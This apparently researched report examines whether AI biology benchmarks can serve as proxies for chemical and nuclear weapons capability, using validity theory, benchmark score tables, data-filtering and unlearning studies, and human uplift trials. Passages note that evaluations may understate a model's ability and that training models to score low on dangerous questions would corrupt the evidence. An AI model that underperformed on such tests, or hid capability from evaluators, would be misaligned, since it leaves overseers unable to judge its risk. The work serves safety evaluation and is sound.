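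Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, recommend reporting uplift as a ratio, $U$, which divides people's performance with AI by their performance without it. They favor the ratio partly because it has no units and allows comparisons across domains. In the multiplying example, $U$ is 3 for both weapons, which hides the difference that matters most for policy. If nobody succeeds without AI and somebody does with it, the ratio becomes infinite, which Vaccaro and colleagues treat as a flag for a novel capability that deserves the closest scrutiny. An infinite ratio is reasonable as a warning, but it can't be used to rank two weapons by danger.

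The example also helps explain why proxies are tempting. Even if testing weapon B directly were legal, researchers would need about 1,700 people with AI help to expect a single success. Assessing the steps separately is more practical. Gupta and colleagues had experts estimate the chance of success for each part of an attack plan and the chance that the whole plan would lead to delivery of the weapon. Such scores could show whether a model had improved the hardest part of a plan or only the parts that were already easy.

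### Whether the same ability drives both results

A biology test needs to meet three conditions to be a sound proxy for another weapon. The same ability has to drive the results in both domains. The thresholds have to correspond, so that a model dangerous in one domain is about as dangerous in the other. And the untested domain must have no route to serious harm that takes less help than the biology tests are designed to detect.

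*Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) examines how to tell whether a test measures a quality such as anxiety or intelligence, which no single observation can settle. Cronbach and Meehl called such a quality a construct. A test has construct validity to the extent that its scores relate to other observations as a theory of the construct predicts. For example, a test of proneness to anxiety should give higher scores to patients diagnosed with anxiety and should agree with other anxiety scales. They called the whole set of predictions a nomological network.

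Cronbach and Meehl warned in 1955, "One does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences." A set of virology questions might measure a model's knowledge of viruses very well but be a poor guide to whether it can help a chemist. A developer therefore needs separate evidence for each inference.

They allow one test to stand in for another only if the two correlate so closely that neither provides appreciable reliable information that the other lacks. Otherwise, researchers must keep both tests or develop a theory of what the tests have in common. A correlation between models' biology and chemistry scores would therefore offer some support for using one as a proxy for the other. But with only an ordinary positive correlation, a model could easily be good at one subject and poor at the other.

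A well-supported theory can sometimes justify treating two measurements as measures of the same thing without comparing them directly. Cronbach and Meehl point out that physicists speak of the temperature of the sun and of a gas in a room, although they measure the two in entirely different ways, because physics explains why both are temperatures. A similar theory of scientific skill in AI could support using biology evaluations as a proxy for chemical and nuclear capability. At present that theory is little more than the observation that similar skills recur across the sciences, which is plausible but has far less support than the physics of temperature.

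A test's success in one domain is weak evidence that it will work in a related one. Cronbach and Meehl discuss a questionnaire that scored people's interests against those typical of various occupations. Students with high engineering scores were mostly in engineering careers 19 years later. This was only a weak reason to trust the scores for other occupations, since interests in art or management might settle later in life. But they thought that if thirty scores had passed the same check, it would be unreasonable to have no confidence in the thirty-first. By analogy, proof that a virology test predicts uplift with biological weapons would slightly strengthen the case for using it to predict uplift with chemical weapons. Successful predictions in several very different fields would strengthen it much more.

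*Position* (2025), a paper against evaluating AI with tests made for humans, notes that benchmark scores may correlate simply because larger models with more training data do better on all of them. This also makes the correlation hard to interpret, but it doesn't necessarily ruin a proxy. If scale improves both biology and chemistry, a biology score may predict chemical ability quite well among ordinary general-purpose models. The prediction becomes risky when a developer trains a model heavily on one science or removes dangerous biology from its training data, because one ability can then change without the other.

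AI researchers often skip this kind of checking. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 articles that introduced tests for language models and found that only 53.4% presented evidence of construct validity. It also found that 61.2% defined what they were testing as a composite of several parts. The paper recommends measuring the parts of a composite separately, and "chemical and biological capability" is plainly a composite.

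Philosophers disagree about what validity requires, and the choice of account affects how much a developer has to show. Freiesleben compares three accounts. The causal account, defended by the psychologist Denny Borsboom, requires that the ability exist and that differences in it cause the differences in scores. The inferential account of Samuel Messick and Michael Kane requires evidence that supports the particular interpretation and use of a score. Freiesleben prefers the third, Cronbach and Meehl's network, for AI, partly because it is unclear what it would mean for a model to possess reasoning as an internal attribute, but accepts that the inferential account has more to offer on the legal and ethical consequences of scores. Safety testing seems to be such a case, because a developer that releases a model without chemical safeguards on the basis of a low biology score has to defend that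 particular use of the score.

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest a way to check a proxy directly. Researchers would measure how much AI helps people with each task in many pairs of proxy and target tasks. They would begin with safe, similar tasks, then see how well the proxy results still predict the target results as the tasks become less alike. To test a biology proxy, for example, they might compare how much AI helps people grow harmless bacteria with how much it helps them synthesise a common medicine. Nobody would have to attempt a weapon, but extending the results from harmless chemistry to chemical weapons would still require judgement.

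The standards Vaccaro and colleagues suggest are too low for clearing a model, however. Their example in the main text is a proxy that explains more than 25% of the variation in performance on other tasks ($R^2 > 0.25$). In the appendix they recommend a minimum correlation of 0.25, which would explain only about 6%. Either might be respectable in behavioural research, but a developer still couldn't predict most of the variation in chemical uplift. They also expect the best predictors to differ by domain, and suggest including biology exams in forecasts of biological uplift and coding tests in forecasts for cyberattacks.

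### Corresponding thresholds and easier routes

Even if biology and chemistry scores were perfectly correlated, biology results could mislead about chemical weapons if the two kinds of weapon require different levels of skill. Suppose that a model's skill in laboratory science is a single number from 0 to 100, and that biology and chemistry tests both measure it exactly. If a model needs a skill of 70 to give serious help with a biological weapon and 50 to give serious help with a chemical weapon (again, invented numbers), a model at 60 is below the biological threshold but above the chemical one. A developer that cleared this model for both weapons because of its biology result would be wrong about chemistry.

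The threshold for each weapon therefore has to come from evidence about that weapon. The Frontier Model Forum notes that capability thresholds are easier to measure than risk thresholds, but measure risk less directly. Two thresholds with the same wording, such as "significantly helps a novice", can represent very different levels of danger if a novice with the same help gets much further with one weapon than with the other.

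Meta's policy shows that whether biology tests are enough depends on what a threshold covers. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) describes the CB1 outcome as the spread of medium-impact biological and chemical weapons to people with low or moderate skill, and CB2 as the spread of high-impact biological weapons to highly skilled people. Meta's tests concentrate on biological agents, which suits CB2. For CB1, Meta needs either separate evidence about chemistry or a good reason to think that biology results also apply to chemistry. Only one test in the report's overview has chemistry in its name. Meta acknowledges that its tests of knowledge and experimental design don't cover every capability that could help in real use.

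Gupta and colleagues made the domains more comparable by requiring every scenario, for all four kinds of weapon, to aim at 100 or more casualties. But they could not make the participants equivalent. Participants planning a chemical, biological or radiological attack needed at least one college-level course in a relevant subject, while those in the nuclear group needed none. That may be sensible, since few people have taken a course in nuclear science, but it means that "non-expert" describes a somewhat different person in each domain.

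A proxy can fail if the untested weapon has an easier route, even when the thresholds for the usual route match. Biology tests tend to concentrate on the difficult parts of making an agent. But an attacker who misused a toxic industrial chemical would not need to synthesize it, and a group that stole fissile material would not need to enrich uranium. The model would have to help with different and perhaps simpler problems, so a low score on difficult laboratory questions would be poor evidence of safety. Because biology scores cannot reveal such shortcuts, someone who understands the untested weapon has to look for them.

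### Carrying a result from one setting to another

A related problem arises in medicine and social science when researchers want to apply an experiment to people who did not take part in it. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, worked out when this is legitimate. They call the property transportability and define it as a "license to transfer causal effects". In their example, researchers run a trial in Los Angeles and want to know what the treatment would do in New York, where people are older on average. If the effect at any given age is the same in both cities, the researchers can reweight the Los Angeles results by the ages of New Yorkers:

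$$P^*(y \mid do(x)) = \sum_z P(y \mid do(x), z)\, P^*(z).$$

Here $y$ is the outcome, $z$ is age and the star marks New York. The expression $do(x)$ means the experimenters set the treatment rather than letting people choose it.

Researchers could use the same formula within biology, with AI access as the treatment and training as $z$. Suppose AI access raises the success rate on a biology task by 20 percentage points for novices and by 5 points for trained people. In a trial with equal numbers of each, the average gain is 12.5 points. If nine in ten likely attackers are novices, the expected average gain among likely attackers is 18.5 points.

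Reweighting adjusts only for a different mix of people, so it can't convert a biology result into a chemistry result. Pearl and Bareinboim draw a diagram of causes and effects and mark every mechanism that may differ between the two settings. Changing the weapon also changes the steps that lead to success, so the outcome must be marked. If every mechanism is marked, results from the first setting can't support conclusions about the second.

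In these terms, the shared-skills argument claims that one mechanism, the effect of AI on a step that both weapons share, needs no mark. If the claim is right, a developer may carry over the rise in $q$ from a biology trial. It still has to estimate $r$, the chance of getting through the remaining steps, from evidence about chemical or nuclear weapons.

Another of their examples shows how a measurement can mislead when it only stands in for the real cause. Suppose the effect of the treatment depends on age, but the researchers know only how well people speak the language, which tends to improve with age. They find that proficiency differs between the cities. This difference has no bearing on the treatment's effect if New Yorkers simply learn the language younger, but it may matter a great deal if they differ in age. The researchers cannot determine which is true from proficiency data alone.

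A low biology score is similarly ambiguous. The model may be weak at scientific reasoning in general, which would also make it less useful to a chemist, or its training data may have contained little biology, which would not affect its chemistry. A developer could find out which explanation is right by looking at the training data or giving the model a few chemistry questions.

Pearl and Bareinboim also discuss surrogate endpoints, which are measurements doctors use in place of an outcome that is slow or costly to observe. Cholesterol, for example, can stand in for heart disease. Once a surrogate is established, companies look for ways to change it directly, and its old relationship with the outcome may no longer hold. The same could happen to biology scores. If developers train models to do badly on dangerous biology questions because scores on those questions determine which safeguards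 are required, low scores will become weaker evidence about chemistry.

Pearl and Bareinboim complain that researchers "declare threats in public and make assumptions in private". Listing reasons why a result might not carry over looks prudent, while stating the assumption needed for it to carry over invites criticism. OpenAI's footnote on biology tests likewise never states what would make a biology score a good indicator of chemical capability. If a developer stated that assumption, chemists could test it.

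### Why ruling out needs more evidence than raising an alarm

Within a single domain, a failed test is often more informative than a passed one. *Dangerous capability tests should be harder*, an essay on the online forum LessWrong, notes that a model that fails is probably safe, while one that passes may or may not be dangerous. This is because a good test measures a skill needed to make the weapon. If making a certain biological weapon requires solving a particular kind of problem, a model that can't solve it can't guide a novice through the whole process.

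This reasoning doesn't hold across domains, because a chemical weapon doesn't require virology. A model that fails a virology test may still be able to help with every step of a chemical attack. But a high virology score remains a useful warning, because it shows that the model has learned at least one difficult laboratory science, and it would be imprudent to assume that it hasn't also learned chemistry.

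An alarm is also easier to justify than a finding of safety, because one plausible way for the model to be dangerous is enough to warrant precautions. To rule out danger, a developer has to exclude every plausible way, which requires all three conditions for a sound proxy to hold at once, including the absence of an easier route.

Tests may also fail to bring out a model's full ability. SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* describes scores as typically lower bounds, because a determined user with better prompts, better tools or additional training may get more out of the model. A low score can rule out a capability only if the testers tried hard enough to draw it out, and *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) argues that no principled method can show whether they did. It adds that the problem is somewhat easier for misuse,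 because testers need only consider what human users can get a model to do. High scores can also mislead, for example if the answers have leaked into the training data, but such errors usually lead to unnecessary caution.

Another invented example shows how the same proxy can be good enough to raise an alarm but too weak to clear a model. Suppose that 80% of the models that are dangerous in chemistry get a high biology score, as do 30% of those that are not. Suppose also that missing a dangerous model is 20 times as bad as adding safeguards that would prevent the harm. The developer should then add safeguards whenever the chance of danger is above 5%.

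For a model that experts at first give a 4% chance of being dangerous in chemistry, a high biology score raises the chance to 10%:

$$\frac{0.04 \times 0.8}{0.04 \times 0.8 + 0.96 \times 0.3} = 0.10.$$

That is enough to justify safeguards. For a model that starts with a 30% chance, a low biology score reduces the chance only to about 11%:

$$\frac{0.3 \times 0.2}{0.3 \times 0.2 + 0.7 \times 0.7} \approx 0.11.$$

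The developer should still add safeguards. A low score would clear this model only if the biology test caught about 91% of the models that are dangerous in chemistry, rather than 80%. Nobody could know whether it did without testing many models in both subjects.

Vaccaro and colleagues want human trials to have at least a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that would be a safety concern. They object to treating "no significant difference" as evidence of safety, since a small trial can easily miss a real effect, and recommend equivalence testing instead. In equivalence testing, researchers set a limit beforehand and must show that the effect is below it. The limit for chemistry has to reflect chemical risk. Vaccaro and colleagues give a fivefold increase as an example of an effect worth detecting, but the threefold increase for weapon A meant one extra success in every ten attempts.

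Developers already act on warnings before they have proof of a dangerous capability. According to *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels*, another LessWrong essay, Anthropic released Claude Mythos and Fable 5 with protective measures for both CB-1 and CB-2, although it judged that the model had reached only CB-1. A developer can likewise add chemical safeguards when a model scores high on biology evaluations, even without evidence of its chemical weapons capability.

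Ruling out by proxy can still work for a model that is far below any dangerous level. *Safety Cases* (2024) argues that developers who rely on a model's inability must show a large margin of safety, because later improvements in how people use the model could make it more capable. It gives GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, as an example of a model unlikely to cause a catastrophe. A model that weak lacks the general skills that any weapon would require, so it hardly matters which subject the tests cover. To make this argument from biology tests, a developer would need to show that the model fails even easy questions about reading a paper or following a procedure, because a model that fails only the virology questions may just be bad at virology.

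## Model scores in biology, chemistry and nuclear science

A biology test is a sound proxy for another science only if the same ability drives results in both. The easiest way to check is to test many models in both subjects and see whether those that do well in biology also do well in the other. Models that do well in biology mostly do well in chemistry too. The correlation looks weaker for physics and mathematics, which matter more for nuclear work, and a developer can break it by removing one science from a model's training data.

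### The WMDP test

Most direct comparisons between biology and chemistry use the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark, which has four-option multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The 1,273 biology questions cover topics such as virology, genetics and the history of bioweapons. The chemistry part, WMDP-Chem, is the 408-question test that Reflection gave Beam, and it ranges from general chemical knowledge to synthesis, purification and analysis.

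The shared format makes the two sets easy to compare, but it also means that scores on both can rise for reasons unrelated to scientific knowledge. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found in *Deep Ignorance* that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the biology set. They then removed every question that three other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868 of the 1,273. If the chemistry questions have similar flaws, a model that is good at spotting them will score higher in both subjects.

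### Meta's comparison of four models

Before releasing Code World Model, which is built for programming, Meta tested it against three other open-weight models. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* gives these WMDP scores, with 95% margins of error:

| Model | Biology (%) | Chemistry (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick (Meta) | 86.4 ± 1.8 | 76.5 ± 4.2 | 9.9 |
| gpt-oss-120b (OpenAI) | 86.3 ± 1.9 | 73.3 ± 4.3 | 13.0 |
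| Qwen3-Coder (Alibaba) | 83.2 ± 2.0 | 65.9 ± 4.6 | 17.3 |
| Code World Model (Meta) | 78.1 ± 2.3 | 64.6 ± 4.5 | 13.5 |

The four models rank in the same order in biology and chemistry, which would happen by chance only one time in 24. But Llama 4 Maverick leads gpt-oss-120b by just 0.1 points in biology, and Qwen3-Coder leads Code World Model by 1.3 points in chemistry, so either pair could easily swap places in another run. The correlation between the biology and chemistry scores is 0.87, but with only four models, its 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.55 to almost 1, or from a moderate negative correlation to a nearly perfect positive one.

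The size of the gap is hard to interpret because the chemistry questions may be harder. *ChemPro* (Baranwal and Vyas, 2026), a set of school-level chemistry questions, includes two tiers that follow the same syllabus but phrase the problems differently. Models scored 13 points lower on average on the tier taken from a competitive entrance exam. A gap of that size between two tests therefore does not necessarily mean that a model knows less about one of the subjects.

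Question difficulty doesn't so easily explain why the gap varies between models, since they all answered the same questions. Qwen3-Coder's score falls 7.4 points more than Llama 4 Maverick's from biology to chemistry. If the errors in the four scores are independent, the margin of error on that difference is about 6.8 points, so the difference only just exceeds it. These two models are also the extremes of the group, which makes a large difference between them more likely to occur by chance. The variation may still be real, because the two models with weak chemistry are both programming models, and specialised training is one thing that could make scores in two sciences diverge.

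The models rank differently on Meta's other tests. On the WMDP cybersecurity questions, gpt-oss-120b comes last with 61.4%. On the Virology Capabilities Test it comes first with 40.7%, against 27.3% for Llama 4 Maverick, although the two were level on WMDP biology. Code World Model, last on most of the biology tests, comes second on BioLP-Bench, in which models look for the mistake that would ruin a laboratory protocol. A developer that used virology as its proxy would have concluded that gpt-oss-120b was clearly the most worrying model in chemistry, but its chemistry score is slightly below Llama 4 Maverick's. Some of the agreement between the two WMDP columns probably comes from their shared format.

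Refusals can also distort these comparisons. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b refused 0.6% of the biology questions and 1.7% of the chemistry questions, too few to matter here. But a model with stricter safety training might refuse many more questions in one subject than in the other. Unless testers count refusals separately, they will underestimate the model's knowledge of that subject.

### Two comparisons that fit less well

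Three of Amazon's Nova models rank differently in biology and chemistry. *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (Krishna, Memelli and colleagues, 2026) reports WMDP biology scores of about 84% for Nova Premier and 82% for both Nova 1.0 Pro and Nova 2.0 Lite. In chemistry, Nova 2.0 Lite leads with 71%, followed by Premier with 66% and 1.0 Pro with 63%. Premier's two-point lead in biology is about the size of the usual margin of error. The eight-point rise in chemistry from 1.0 Pro to 2.0 Lite is harder to attribute to chance, and a developer tracking only the WMDP biology score would have missed it.

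Reflection's Beam scored low in chemistry but came first on the test about dangerous pathogens. That ranking is weak evidence against a link between biology and chemistry scores, because only one point separated the top five models. Biology and chemistry scores correspond more closely for the other models in the *Beam Model Technical Report*. GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 scored 77.5% and 77% in chemistry, just behind the leader, GLM-5.3. GLM-5.2 also had the best virology score, and Kimi K3 led the tests on molecular biology and advanced research problems. Beam seems to be an exception to a real pattern, the kind of case a safety test most needs to catch.

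### Thousands of models and 56 subjects

Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026) used a much larger dataset in *LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task Learning*. It contained the answers that 4,272 models gave to 13,232 questions from MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions from school to professional level. They scored every model on each of 56 subjects, then correlated the scores for each pair of subjects. All the correlations were positive, ranging from 0.489 to 0.991, with a median of 0.916.

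They also estimated a general trait for each model, which gives the single ranking that best matches all 56 subjects at once. The table shows how closely the rankings in some subjects matched this general ranking, where 1 means identical.

| Subject | Rank correlation with the general trait |
|---|---|
| College biology | 0.997 |
| High school chemistry | 0.984 |
| Virology | 0.981 |
| College chemistry | 0.964 |
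| College physics | 0.928 |
| High school physics | 0.906 |
| High school mathematics | 0.886 |
| College mathematics | 0.442 |

Biology and chemistry scores both follow the general trait closely, which is good evidence that one predicts the other. Physics scores depart from it more, and college mathematics scores depart from it a great deal. Xie and colleagues found that, apart from the general trait, subjects differed mainly in how quantitative they were. If that carries over to weapons-related knowledge, biology scores should predict chemistry scores fairly well and nuclear engineering scores less well.

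These figures make the evidence for the proxy look stronger than it is. The method estimates each subject partly from the others because some subjects have few questions, and this makes the rankings in the table more similar. The median of 0.916 comes from raw scores, so it isn't affected. About 98% of the models are community variants of a fairly small set of base models, so there are far fewer than 4,272 independent cases.

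The range of models matters most. They run from 1 billion to 238 billion parameters, and a comparison of very weak models with strong ones will produce a high correlation between almost any two subjects. In the same way, height and vocabulary go together in a school with pupils aged from five to sixteen, but hardly at all within one class. A developer deciding whether to release a new model wants to know about models of roughly the same strength. If biology scores within that group have only a fraction $u$ of the spread in the whole population, and chemistry scores scatter around them as much as before, a correlation of $r$ falls to

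$$r' = \frac{u\,r}{\sqrt{1 - r^2 + u^2 r^2}}.$$

With $r = 0.916$ and a third of the original spread, $r'$ is about 0.61.

### A general factor across benchmarks

Factor analysis is a statistical method for finding a few hidden variables that could account for the correlations among many tests. Researchers who apply it to language models keep finding one large general factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed 156 models on ten widely used benchmarks and found that a single factor explained 75% of the variation. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), one component explained 90% of the variation among 19 models on five tests covering general knowledge, mathematics, programming and graduate-level science.

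Earlier studies found either a weaker general factor or several factors. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reviews two of them. One used 29 models and split their performance into three factors: language modelling, comprehension and reasoning. The average correlation between tasks was 0.56. Comprehension had a correlation of 0.70 with the logarithm of the number of parameters, so a good part of what looks like general ability may just be model size. In the other study, the average correlation between tests was 0.73, and a general factor explained 65.6% of the variation.

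The percentages are easier to use when converted to correlations. If two tests share only one factor, the correlation between them is the product of each test's correlation with that factor. Two typical tests would then correlate at about 0.75 if the factor explains 75% of the variation, and at about 0.66 if it explains 65.6%. Two MMLU subjects tend to correlate at about 0.9, but they have the same format and often the same style of question. For a biology test and a chemistry test that different people wrote in different formats, 0.7 may be a better guess.

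A large general factor doesn't guarantee that a particular pair of tests will be strongly correlated. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* reports a correlation of only 0.04 between HumanEval, a programming test, and MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. That figure could be based on as few as five models, so it may be due to chance. Even so, a developer that uses one test as a proxy for another needs the correlation between those two tests rather than an average over other pairs.

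### Civil nuclear knowledge

Good public tests of nuclear knowledge are scarce. Yuchi, Kucer and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory built one for *NuclearQAv2* (2026), drawing on a civil nuclear engineering textbook. It has 1,239 questions: 750 true-or-false or yes-or-no questions, 206 that need a calculation, and 283 that need a short answer in words. A typical question asks for the name of nuclei with the same number of protons but different numbers of neutrons (isotopes). Calculated answers count as correct if they are within 15% of the right answer.

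Of the nine models tested, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored highest at 79.2%, narrowly ahead of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.2, while Amazon's Nova Pro scored 60.4%. If this is the Nova 1.0 Pro that Amazon tested, it can be compared with gpt-oss-120b in both subjects. The two are about four points apart on WMDP biology and 19 points apart on nuclear engineering, a much larger gap than their biology scores alone would suggest.

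Part of that difference may be an artefact. Nova Pro got only 57% of the true-or-false questions right, well below Llama 3 8B, a much smaller model. Mistral 7B got 38%. Guessing would score about 50%, so Mistral 7B was probably failing to give its answers in the strict format the scoring required, and Nova Pro may have had the same problem. On the short verbal answers, which another AI model graded for meaning, Nova Pro was only 7.5 points behind gpt-oss-120b.

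The models differ more on calculations than on factual questions. The four strongest score within about one point of each other on the true-or-false questions, but their calculation scores range from 66.5% to 79.1%. GPT-5.2 has the lowest of these calculation scores despite leading the four on facts. This fits Xie and colleagues' finding that quantitative subjects depart most from the general trait. A biology test that mostly measures recall may therefore predict a model's knowledge of nuclear engineering better than its ability to do the calculations.

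NuclearQAv2 covers reactors and basic nuclear physics, not weapons. A model with a low score might still give useful help with smuggling or handling radioactive sources, which require other knowledge.

### What a correlation allows

Suppose a developer knows the correlation between biology and chemistry scores, and knows that its model is safely below the point at which its biology capability becomes dangerous. How likely is the model to be dangerous in chemistry already?

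Put both subjects on a standard scale, where one unit is one standard deviation across models, and set the danger line at 0 for each. If the two scores follow a joint normal distribution with correlation $r$, then among models with a biology score of $b$, chemistry scores average $rb$ and have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{1-r^2}$. The chance that chemistry is above a danger line at $c$ is

$$P = 1 - \Phi\!\left(\frac{c - rb}{\sqrt{1-r^2}}\right),$$

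where $\Phi$ is the share of a standard normal distribution below a given value. For a model one unit below the line in biology and a correlation of 0.9, chemistry scores average −0.9 with a standard deviation of 0.44. The danger line is then about two standard deviations above the average, and the chance of crossing it is 2%.

| Biology score | Chemistry danger line | Correlation 0.9 | Correlation 0.7 |
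|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0 | 2% | 16% |
| −1 | −0.5 | 18% | 39% |
| −0.3 | 0 | 27% | 38% |

Even a correlation of 0.7 leaves about one chance in six that the model is dangerous in chemistry. Misjudging the threshold for danger matters just as much. If chemistry becomes dangerous half a unit earlier than the developer thinks, the chance in the best case rises from 2% to 18%, even though the correlation hasn't changed. Testing more models in both subjects wouldn't reveal this mistake.

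The bottom row is probably the most realistic for a leading developer, whose new models tend to be near or over the line. At 0.3 units below the line, the chance of danger is more than one in four even with a correlation of 0.9. A developer that adds safeguards whenever that chance exceeds 5% could forgo them only for the model in the top row, and only with the higher correlation.

Model scores may not follow a normal distribution. Xie and colleagues avoided assuming one because models' abilities can be skewed or fall into clusters. A model with heavy extra training in chemistry belongs to a different cluster from general-purpose models, so a formula fitted to general-purpose models will make its combination of scores look far less likely than it is.

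### Removing biology from the training data

Correlations across ordinary models can't show whether abilities in biology and chemistry depend on each other or merely improve together as models grow. Removing a model's knowledge of one science and then testing it on the other can provide better evidence.

O'Brien and colleagues trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on a full dataset and some on a filtered one. Their stronger filter removed every document containing at least two terms from a list related to biological threats, about 8% of the total. In the last phase of training, a gentler version used a second AI model to keep harmless documents that the list had flagged. When the researchers scored each possible answer separately, so that a model couldn't compare the options, the filtered models did no better than chance on WMDP biology. Their general abilities barely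 changed, including their average score on the 53 MMLU subjects outside biology.

Only two of the 53 subjects in that average are chemistry, so a ten-point drop in both would have lowered the average by about 0.4 points. The result rules out a general collapse in scientific knowledge, but it doesn't show that the models kept all their chemistry knowledge. MMLU chemistry also covers ordinary exam material, not weapons-related chemistry.

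*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) tested removing individual words or word fragments from training data instead of whole documents, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. In a model of 1.8 billion parameters, the filter reduced medical ability as much as making training 7,000 times less efficient would have, and the effect grew with model size. The models kept their abilities in related fields, so a developer could presumably remove dangerous biology and leave chemistry largely intact. A low biology score from such a model would suggest that the filter had worked, but would not be evidence about its chemical weapons capability.

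Anthropic filtered pretraining data for all four kinds of weapon at once. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) reports that this cut the models' margin over random guessing on a test of harmful capabilities by 33%, while the models kept their useful abilities. Raw accuracy fell only slightly, from 33.7% to 30.8%. If guessing scores 25%, the margin fell from 8.7 points to 5.8. Because the filter covered every kind of weapon and the headline result is a single score, the experiment can't show whether removing biology data alone would have affected performance in chemistry.

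Filtering may work less well on stronger models. In *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform*, a series of forum posts, O'Brien finds it difficult to reconcile these positive results with negative ones from OpenAI. One commenter doubted that a capable model with broad knowledge of chemistry and biology would stay ignorant of the dangerous parts, since it could work them out from the rest. If that is right, the sciences become harder to separate as models improve, and biology would be a better proxy for chemistry in the most capable models.

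According to Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025), OpenAI said it had filtered the training data of its open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, for harmful content, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge". Yet in Meta's comparison the model tied for first place on WMDP biology and led by a wide margin on virology. If the filter had removed much of what these tests measure, the model's biology score should have dropped towards its chemistry score, but the gap between them is an unremarkable 13 points. Without an unfiltered version of the model for comparison, nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether the filter did little or removed knowledge that the tests don't cover.

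Developers can also suppress a model's knowledge after training, a process called unlearning. O'Brien and colleagues tried one such method, circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal activity when it processes dangerous text. It lowered WMDP biology scores about as much as filtering did, again with little effect on general abilities. A low biology score that results from unlearning or filtering is no reason to expect a low chemistry score.

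### Knowledge scores and practical help

A model can become much more useful without scoring higher on a knowledge test. Krishna and colleagues report that Nova 1.0 Pro and Nova 2.0 Lite both scored 82% on WMDP biology. Yet the score rose from 11% to 24% on BioLP-Bench, from 15% to 29% on the Virology Capabilities Test, and from 34% to 49% on another test of faulty laboratory protocols. WMDP biology had probably become too easy to measure the improvement. The WMDP chemistry score rose from 63% to 71%, so the models may have improved in both sciences, even though the WMDP scores show a gain only in chemistry.

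Amazon's tests include no close chemical equivalent of those troubleshooting tasks. In the nearest test, a model has to recognise 105 chemicals from images of their structure. The scoring gives credit for accurate answers about safe chemicals and for refusals about dangerous ones, so a higher score could mean more skill, more caution or both. Without a practical chemistry test, a developer can compare its model's knowledge of biology and chemistry but not its ability to solve problems in them.

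Written questions also don't measure what a model can do with tools. Baranwal and Vyas tested ChemCrow, an AI agent with chemistry software, on their hardest multiple-choice questions. It scored 68%, compared with 71% for GPT-4o without the tools. Exam questions rarely call for such tools, so someone planning a real synthesis might get much more from the agent than the scores suggest.

The filtered models are the clearest case of a low score that understates what a model can do. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 new biology questions and asked them with and without a passage that contained the answer. The filtered models did well when they had the passage, although they lacked the knowledge themselves. The models with circuit breaking did badly even with the passage. Two models with equally low WMDP scores could therefore differ greatly in how much they help someone who has found the right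 paper but can't understand it. O'Brien and colleagues add that a person who can give a model a search tool can also search without the model, so the uplift may be small. Its size depends on how much of the difficulty lies in finding the paper and how much in understanding it, which only a test with human participants can measure.

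## Trials of AI help within biology and within chemistry

Researchers have run uplift trials in biology using computer-based questions, written attack plans and laboratory work. Models helped a great deal with the questions and plans, but the laboratory results are much less clear. In chemistry, Scale AI, which builds tests and training data for AI developers, published results from written questions in October 2026.

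### Biology tasks on a computer

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, tested biology novices on eight sets of tasks, the longest of which allowed 13 hours. Ten people with backgrounds such as English and philosophy answered the written questions over two months, alternating between using models and using only the internet. Another 47, who had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program, did longer coding and problem-solving tasks, typically one each, either with models or without. The models included OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and, from halfway through, Claude Opus 4.

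Average accuracy rose from about 5% without models to over 17% with them. Zhang and colleagues describe the novices with models as 4.16 times more accurate, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.63 to 6.87. But they label the interval as one for an odds ratio, and the 4.16 seems to be an odds ratio too. An odds ratio divides the odds of a right answer with models by the odds without them. The share of right answers rose about 3.5-fold. The gain is large by either measure, but the difference matters when someone compares the figure with a ratio from another trial.

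On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 5.1% without models and 27.7% with them, compared with 22.2% for expert virologists. On the test about dangerous pathogens, novices' scores rose from 10.4% to 41.3% with models, and experts scored 31%. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question, so they might have done better with more time. They outscored novices who used models on only one of the four tests with an expert average, the one on routine laboratory knowledge.

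Models made no clear difference in one set of tasks, on virology design, where participants scored 58.2% without a model and 53.4% with one. Zhang and colleagues had given everyone the scientific paper behind the task, which they suspect left less for models to add. If so, finding the right paper would have been much of the difficulty. The result is shaky, though, because they also accidentally left out part of the instructions and some models refused to help.

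Novices often did worse with a model than the model did alone. On the routine laboratory test, models alone scored 49.2% and novices using them scored 25.3%. Most participants tried to check the models' answers, but those who deferred to the models more tended to do better. A model's biology score can therefore overstate how well a novice will do with it, even when the whole task is done on a computer.

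### Anthropic's planning trial

Planning is closer to what an attacker would do than answering exam questions. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes a trial in which participants had up to two days to write a complete plan for acquiring a biological weapon. A control group had basic internet resources, and a second group also had Claude Opus 4 with its safeguards removed. Biodefence experts graded the plans on the key steps. The group with Claude made far fewer critical mistakes and, according to the model's system card, scored 2.53 times as high as the control group on average. The result contributed to Anthropic's decision to release Opus 4 under ASL-3 protections.

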